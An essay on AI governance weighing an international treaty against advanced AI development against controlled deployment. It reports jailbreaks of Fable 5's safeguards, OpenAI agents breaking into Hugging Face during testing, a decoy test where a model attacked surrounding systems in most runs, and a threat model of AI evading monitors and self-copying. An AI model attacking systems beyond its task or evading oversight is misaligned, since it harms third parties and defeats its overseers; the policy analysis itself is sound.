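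American politicians disagree about whether to restrict advanced AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause its development and ban superintelligence. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he calls "almost completely good", but he adds that "we have to be careful". A leader who sees so little danger is like the optimistic state in the assurance game. Inspections alone would not persuade that state to hold back.

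## How development could be prevented

Researchers have drafted agreements that would bind rival governments to limit AI development. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Peter Barnett, one of those colleagues, later based *The Closing Window* on the same design. The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

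### Limits on training

The draft measures a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it beforehand |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions |
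| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Banned |

In 2025, sixteen H100s, an NVIDIA chip then common in data centres, cost about $500,000. Training a model on them at a realistic speed would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in two years. The upper limit is well below what the most advanced models use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much computation, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because better training methods will produce more capable models with the same amount.

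To train a model in the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors the code and data and use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from either country could refuse permission. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the agreement's technical body could order a pause.

Much AI activity would stay legal. People could keep using existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement took effect. Companies could develop AI for specific purposes, such as drug discovery, and the technical body could exempt larger training runs for self-driving cars or medicine. Data centres could remain privately owned.

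### Finding the chips and watching them

Each member would have 120 days to gather every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into data centres that it had declared to the technical body. Large centres would stay where they were, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. To find undeclared clusters, governments would check sales records and electricity use, interview technicians and share intelligence.

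Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the upper limit in about 12 days but would take more than three years to reach a hundred times the limit. The agreement would therefore have a good chance of detecting a large secret project, but a much poorer chance of detecting one that slightly exceeded the limit.

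Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. This is easier than finding existing ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would install cameras in the data centres, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips running one, so slow cables allow a model to be run but not trained on a large scale. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

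The United States and China would form the council that runs the agreement, though they could admit others. Each would also use its own intelligence services to monitor the other. Members could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site, which is a serious weakness. A veto would look very suspicious, though, and the draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers, who might reveal what inspectors had not been allowed to see.

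### Why the design also limits research

A limit on computation weakens as training methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous model needs C times the permitted amount today, and that better methods divide the amount by g every year. The model fits under the limit after t years, where

t = ln C / ln g

If C is 1,000, the limit stops working after about 6.3 years at the slowest rate that Peter Barnett cites (g = 3) and about 1.7 years at the fastest (g = 60). The last column of the table shows the result if limits on research reduce g to 1.3, a value chosen for illustration.

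| Computation needed today, compared with the limit | g = 60 | g = 3 | g = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.1 years | 4.2 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 times | 1.7 years | 6.3 years | 26 years |
| 10,000 times | 2.2 years | 8.4 years | 35 years |

Making the limit ten times stricter adds only about two years at the slow rate and less than seven months at the fast one. Slowing research from a factor of 3 a year to 1.3 adds about twenty years in the middle row. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of progress at the slow rate.

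The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread training over small unmonitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Some of this research would be prohibited, and members could not fund, publish or teach it. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite a 1946 American law, still in force, as a precedent. It makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government.

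Limits on what people may study do little if AI systems do the research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of doing AI research, which is partly why they would let everyone keep running them. That judgement may already be out of date. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models now write their own internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could drive advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. An agreement signed once AI drives such advances would also have to restrict some inference, which is much harder because a few chips can run a finished model.

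Pachocki has proposed a different kind of limit, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word. A lower score means better prediction, and developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better training methods would not weaken this limit in the same way, because they would lower the score. But inspectors would need access to the model, and the score might not reflect abilities that a model gains from later training or from working longer on a problem. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting computation instead.

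### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that would make such an agreement much harder or impossible. The table sorts them by whether he thinks governments could reverse them.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Developers learn to deceive the monitors | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones | |
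| Training limits | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail | Methods keep improving; a new approach needs far less computation, or gets more from inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; one spreads by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states won't punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | |

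Most of the reversible changes are political, and the changes he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software that people can copy. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, but it can't make researchers forget a better way to train models. This difference supports his advice to start early, even while the politics look hopeless.

The 15 developments also contribute to one another. According to Peter Barnett, eight of them could lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model, which for him includes one that could help build a dangerous successor. Some developments have partial remedies. For example, if developers learned to train models across many small sites, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a competent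 state might disguise the traffic.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and he gives no probabilities. His view that company influence is reversible seems optimistic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, says AI companies blocked even narrow technical rules for years, and they now have far more money to spend on lobbying.

### Export controls as partial prevention

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls are a partial form of prevention, because they are meant to slow development in one country while it continues in others.

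Export controls on chips have not stopped Chinese developers from following closely. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei's estimate for late 2026 is similar. These figures don't show that the policy failed, because the gap might have closed without the controls. China also has a growing chip industry, which Scher and colleagues say already produces some notable AI chips.

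Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. According to AP, Congress questioned Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, in December 2026 about an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, which lawmakers feared could have helped China get more powerful chips. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz alleges in his newsletter *AI #195* that the suspected spy's companies smuggled billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips, but his figure is not an official finding.

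Even the lowest estimate would be a problem for a ban, because 10,000 smuggled H100s in one place could exceed the draft agreement's upper limit in little more than a day. Smuggled chips are also harder to trace because they leave fewer sales records.

American policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed. Controls on chip-making machines probably matter more in the long run, because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them.

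An international agreement would change the purpose of these controls. They now keep chips out of China. Under the draft agreement, China would help run the system, and the controls would apply to countries that did not join. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. Sales of chip-making machines would need American and Chinese consent, in case a country joined, built its own chip industry and then left.

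### Enforcement and the threat of sabotage

Under the draft, governments would be expected to start with diplomacy, trade sanctions and visa bans. If these failed and there was credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the danger had passed. It could not take territory or overthrow the government, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to countries that had never signed.

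Supporters of a ban often emphasise the milder measures. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion (2026) that members could deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. Those measures may work against a country that needs foreign chips, but they did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. The draft includes force because a similar failure with superintelligence might be irreversible.

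The provision on force is dangerous, though. Under the draft's definitions, members must assume that any unauthorised training run above the limits aims at superintelligence, even one meant for translating legal documents. A government could use that assumption as an excuse to attack a rival. An air strike on a country with nuclear weapons might start the kind of catastrophe that the agreement was meant to prevent. If the violator were the United States or China, no other country could easily force it to stop.

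In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (who now leads Meta's AI work) proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argued that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of this would discourage any state from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from quietly corrupting a training run to attacking a data centre's power supply or bombing the building.

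A small example shows when the threat would work. Suppose that holding back is worth 3 to a state, finishing its project alone is worth 4, and losing the project to sabotage leaves it with 1. If s is the chance of successful sabotage, building is worth

4(1 − s) + s = 4 − 3s

which is less than 3 when s is above one third. A rival that has an 80% chance of noticing the project, and then a 50% chance of wrecking it, brings s to 40%, so the threat works. If the builder hides the project well enough to lower the chance of discovery to 50%, s falls to 25% and the builder goes ahead.

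Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make a similar criticism. Rivals can probably see and reach today's projects because training takes thousands of chips, but they might not be able to if it took fewer. Security would also have to keep terrorists from stealing a model while still letting foreign governments spy on the project and damage it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under a coordinated halt. The comparison is somewhat generous to the halt, which is their own proposal, because it assumes that states have already agreed to one.

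Another problem is deciding when to act. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate against an attack that everyone can see, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires it to strike first, based on a guess about how close its rival is to superintelligence. If it waits too long, it may lose the chance to stop the project, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial model. A developer can also rebuild in secret, as Iraq did after 1981.

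### Would a ban need a surveillance state?

At a New York conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

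The pause Hendrycks proposed wouldn't fit Hodak's description, at least at first. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and governments could put inspectors in them without watching ordinary people. The US already stations government inspectors at nuclear power plants and doesn't let slaughterhouses operate without one. A narrower measure would need even less monitoring. Amodei opposes a general halt, but according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), he wants regulators to be able to stop individual training runs that lack adequate safeguards.

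Hodak's objection is stronger against the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. That agreement would cover clusters as small as 16 chips, and some researchers would have to account to foreign officials for their work. Few individuals own that many chips, so most people would never notice the rules, but thousands of scientists would lose freedoms they now take for granted.

The surveillance would also have to spread if training needed fewer and fewer computers. At the slow rate of progress, the smallest cluster that inspectors needed to watch would shrink to a third of its size each year, until they had to watch home computers too. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor home computers, and that trying would be morally undesirable. They propose limiting research so that the number of computers to watch stops growing. Hodak is therefore probably wrong about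 the first years of a pause, but he could be right about a long ban that failed to slow research.

Bostrom considers the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what would happen if one ball were black, meaning a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Suppose anyone could have made an atomic bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would use it. Civilisation could then survive only if governments could watch nearly everyone closely enough to stop those few in time, and cooperate well enough to leave no safe havens. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could support a tyranny, but presents them as what survival would require in such a world.

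Opponents of prevention can use this argument, because it shows how far a government might go to stop a dangerous technology. But it is at least as strong an argument against waiting. Only a few organisations can try to build superintelligence now, so it doesn't yet resemble the bomb made of glass and metal. If training becomes cheap, governments that want to control how people use AI will face the same choice between close surveillance and accepting the danger.

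### Benefits, power and secret projects

A ban would also have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and sacrificing the American lead in AI. People would keep today's models but could improve them only slightly, perhaps for decades. If better general models would have led to new medicines, some patients would die for lack of them. Exemptions for medical AI would reduce this loss, and Hendrycks argues that the leading companies other than Google put very few people on healthcare. His argument is weak because a general model can help medical researchers even if its developer does no healthcare work itself.

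The agreement would also concentrate power. The United States and China could amend it without a vote by the other members, and each could veto medium-sized training runs in any member country. Smaller countries might reasonably see this as two rich states keeping control of a technology that everyone wants. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting authoritarian regime as moderate under a halt, the same as under light regulation.

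Secret projects would be hard to rule out. A government might hide chips on a military base, where it could plausibly refuse to admit foreign inspectors. But it would have to trust every researcher it recruited to keep quiet about work that some of them might consider suicidal. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the agreement so that they could race against it.

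A state could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it already had, since the draft lets data centres keep running. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would reach a hundred times the upper limit in about 12 days, which would leave other governments little time to respond. A member that wanted to leave legally would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters first, but a government planning to cheat would ignore that rule.

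Destroying all AI chips and closing the factories would lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but would also eliminate the benefits of existing models. Scher and colleagues mention a compromise that they left out of the draft, in which the United States and China would each install switches that could permanently shut down the other's chips.

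## How use could be controlled after development

Once a developer has trained a powerful model, companies and governments can still limit who uses it and for what purpose. They had to do this under pressure in 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI both built models that could find and exploit flaws in well-protected software with little human help.

### The available controls

Most of these controls work only if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. For example, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, so it can study attempts to get around the safeguards.

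A developer can also vet its customers. This is particularly useful in cybersecurity, because a defender who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may send the same request. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* reduces obstacles for approved defenders but still prohibits them from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

For other customers, developers train the model to decline dangerous requests and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block suspicious ones. Some users try to get past these defences with jailbreaks, prompts that trick the model or the classifiers. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one forbidden behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that probably no company can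 stop every jailbreak at present. It therefore tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to catch the ones that work.

Adding layers of defence helps a great deal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). If a classifier then stopped nine in ten of the requests that got past the model, that chance would fall to about 8%. Real attempts are not independent, and the company can close an account after the first few, though this helps only if the attacker can't easily open another.

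Filters also block many innocent people, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic knowingly sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

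In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users and admits more as it learns what they do with the model and which safeguards fail. It can stop or reverse the process at any stage until it publishes the weights.

Governments can also require licences and audits. A licensing law would forbid companies from releasing a powerful model until officials or approved auditors had tested it. The United States has so far preferred a voluntary system. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

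Finally, the law can forbid particular uses. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans some systems that score people by their social behaviour, and ordinary criminal law already covers hacking and fraud. These laws apply even to someone who runs an open-weight model at home, beyond the control of any AI company, but they deter only people who think they might be caught.

### Claude Mythos Preview

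In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing* page, the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were to use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

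In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The slow part of the work was now what people had to do after a flaw was found: confirm it, tell the software's maintainers and get a fix to users. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company says it will shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

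The restrictions may have failed within days. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes reports that outsiders had used the model through a contractor's systems, which Anthropic was investigating. Each additional partner is another possible source of leaks. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. However, leaked access does less lasting damage than leaked weights because the company can shut it off.

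### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both versions from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

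Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what had alarmed the government. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

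On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interfered more often with ordinary programming. According to Sobhan, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

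The order almost immediately cut off access to the two models worldwide, which no government could have done with open-weight models. Some European politicians were alarmed and called it a "kill switch". Anthropic says it wants the government to have the legal power to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair process. It also argues that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no frontier company could release a new model. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, warns that a process with unknown standards might reward companies for good relations with officials as much as for safety.

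### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted some of Astra's abilities instead of withholding the whole model. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. In tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), although OpenAI would not name the organisations. More defenders were to get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI warned other users that its safeguards might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work not obviously related to cybersecurity.

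### Time to prepare

Controlled use lets people keep most of a model's benefits. Glasswing's partners could not have found so many flaws so quickly if nobody had trained Mythos Preview. Attackers would not have had such a model either, so the net benefit depends on how many of the flaws they would have found without one. Officials can also base rules on evidence, because they can test a finished model instead of guessing what it will be able to do.

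It also gives society time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems people develop, and how those systems spread, gets harder as the number of developers grows. It recommends that governments also work on reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a similar case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner says this confuses controlling the most advanced models with controlling every model that reaches a given level of ability. The best model in the world costs more to train each year, so only a few developers can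 afford it and governments can keep track of them. But the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a government that wants to stop novices from getting help with a biological weapon must restrict more people and more computers every year.

She imagines nuclear bombs needing less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants but would eventually have to suspect anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

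Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a frontier model first gains a dangerous ability and when cheap models can match it. During that time, governments could help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight models or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She admits the buffer may still be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

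The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argued for resilience, by which they mean the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and again in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think non-proliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. Resilience spreads the defences across society. For example, someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can make all of these harder to obtain.

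Those who favor controlling use after development cite the internet as their main historical example. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, but governments did not restrict access to computers. Software makers rewarded people who reported flaws, tested programs automatically and issued fixes faster. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and because anyone could use these tools, defenders used them too.

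This precedent is less reassuring for a model like Astra, which can both find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. Most of the older tools left the second step to a skilled person. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the change won't be smooth, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of government power. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June order on Fable 5 did all three. But the normal process has produced little resilience so far. They blame this partly on the number of institutions that would have to cooperate, since the US federal government is bad at arranging such cooperation. Lack of political will, a common objection to an AI treaty, is a problem for resilience too.

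### How long the buffer lasts

An AI company can control access to its own model but not to another developer's similar open-weight model. The usual way to estimate how long open-weight models take to catch up is to ask how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag at four months in May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives several more estimates.

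| What was compared | When | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Cyber ability (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two cyber estimates use different tests and different models, so they don't show that the lag has grown since July. All the estimates may also be too low. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Even a lag of eight months instead of four would leave little time to repair the software that hospitals and power grids depend on.

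As a rough estimate from the Glasswing figures, software makers would have to fix about 330 flaws a week to fix ten thousand within seven months, or nearly 600 a week to do it within four. The work is spread over many organisations, and an open-weight model might not find all the same flaws. But users also have to install the fixes before they are protected.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, had turned published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. American controls on Mythos or Astra could not have prevented this.

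Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on managing AI risks, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. The Next Web adds that the voluntary American review reportedly does not cover open-weight models, which people can run without any company's safeguards.

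### When one copy is enough

Controlling use is harder if a single copy of a model could cause a catastrophe. Peter Barnett thinks training such a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If running it takes eight chips, those used for training could later form 1,250 to 12,500 clusters, each able to run the model.

Peter Barnett describes two ways to watch those clusters. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as designing a biological weapon, or they could check that the chips run only approved models. Either way, governments would first have to find even small clusters and bring them under supervision, which may be too difficult.

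Ordering the developer to delete a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because nobody can prove it was deleted and the developer could keep a copy far more easily than an outsider could steal one. Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to monitor any developer that trains such a model, though he warns that the weights may have been copied elsewhere before monitoring starts. If only a small group has the weights, the authorities might still stop them from spreading further.

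This argument applies only to models so dangerous that even one copy could do serious harm. Where harm grows with the number of users, as with fraud, keeping most people from using a model still prevents most of the harm.

### Harm before release

Controls on customers do not prevent harm that arises inside the developer's laboratory. No customer was involved in the accidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI said the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack, which implies that those safeguards were not in place during the test.

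OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to other situations because OpenAI designed the test with the earlier incident in mind.

Developers can apply controls on use to their own staff and machines. They can isolate test systems from the internet, monitor models and stop them automatically, and OpenAI says it now does all three. But a law that covers only released products would leave these measures up to the company, and Lawfare warns that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally.

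### Which dangers the approach suits

Controls on use work best against people whom a company or the police can identify. A customer who asks a hosted model for help with an attack leaves a record, and may lose the account or go to prison. Many criminals will decide that the risk isn't worth taking, much as they avoid moving stolen money through a bank that checks its customers. A few determined people will get through, so these controls suit dangers that society can survive a few times while it improves its defences.

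These checks work less well against thieves and foreign governments, who can avoid them if they obtain the weights. Protecting the weights is then the main safeguard, and it has to work every time. Governments also have reason to keep powerful models for their own use. The US government was among the first users of Astra's full cyber abilities, and a licence issued by that government will not restrain it.

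The approach is weakest against a system that acts against its operators. Toner excludes this danger from her argument. She says people have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Andrea Miotti argues in Persuasion that pre-release reviews and export controls fall far short because a superintelligence would pursue its own goals instead of serving as somebody's tool. That claim is too strong for today's models, since monitoring can catch and stop some unauthorised actions.

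Monitoring would be much less useful against a system that could evade it and copy itself to other computers, because no company could then stop it by closing an account or switching off a server. Peter Barnett cites a RAND report on last resorts for that situation, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

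## Choosing between prevention and controlled use

Controls on use can fail, and so can a ban. Suppose a government can either let careful developers build superintelligence under strict controls, or join other governments in trying to stop everyone from building it. Let r1 be the risk of catastrophe in the first case. In the second, let q be the chance that prevention holds, and let r2 be the risk of catastrophe if it fails and less careful developers build the system. If prevention holds, there is no superintelligence to cause a catastrophe, so the overall risk of trying it is (1 − q) × r2. This is smaller than r1 when

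q > 1 − r1/r2

| Risk if careful developers build (r1) | Risk if prevention fails (r2) | Prevention is safer if its chance of holding exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 20% | 90% |
| 9% | 10% | 10% |

Only the ratio of r1 to r2 affects the threshold. Someone who puts the risks at 40% and 80% needs the same confidence in prevention as someone who puts them at 5% and 10%. People can therefore be terrified of superintelligence and still prefer controls, if they think careful developers would make it much safer and a ban would probably collapse.

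People who agree on how likely a ban is to succeed can still disagree about whether to try one. Barnett and Scher think any superintelligence built soon would by default escape human control, so they expect careful developers to do little better than careless ones. That puts r1 close to r2 and makes prevention worth trying even if it will probably fail. Amodei believes that people can build superintelligence safely, which makes r1 much smaller than r2, so he would have to be very confident that a ban would work before preferring it.

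The inevitability premise sets q, the chance that prevention succeeds, to zero. Trying prevention then carries the risk r2, the risk when prevention fails, so the premise favors controlled use only if r2 is larger than r1, the risk when prevention isn't tried. Step 4 of the inevitability argument claims that it is larger, so that failed prevention is worse than none. This is plausible if a ban only drives careful developers out of the field. But if the failed ban gave safety researchers ten more years, r2 might be smaller than r1, in which case trying prevention would be safer even though it was certain to fail.

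The model also understates the risk of controlled use, because it assumes that careful developers will build advanced AI first. Suppose that r1 is 2%, r2 is 20%, and there is a 40% chance that a careless developer is first despite the controls. The risk under controlled use is then 9.2%, and prevention needs only a 54% chance of holding, instead of 90%, to be as safe.

### What a delay is worth

In this model, a ban that lasts twenty years and then collapses counts as a failure. To give it some credit, suppose that safety research reduces the risk by a fraction g each year. If the ban collapses after T years, the risk is then

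r2 × (1 − g)^T

With r1 at 10%, r2 at 20% and g at 10%, the risk after a collapse drops below r1 once the ban has lasted just under seven years. A ban that lasted longer would be safer than building now under controls, even if everyone knew it would eventually fail.

A sudden catch-up could cancel this gain. If a ban stops large training runs but chips and training methods keep improving, developers could jump several generations ahead when it ends, without having learned from the models in between. At the slowest rate of progress that Peter Barnett cites, a factor of 3 a year, five years of better methods would make the same chips 243 times as effective. If governments also restricted research and reduced the factor to 1.3, the jump would be less than fourfold. Ending a ban on training alone is therefore more dangerous than ending one that also covers research, but the broader ban restricts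 freedom more.

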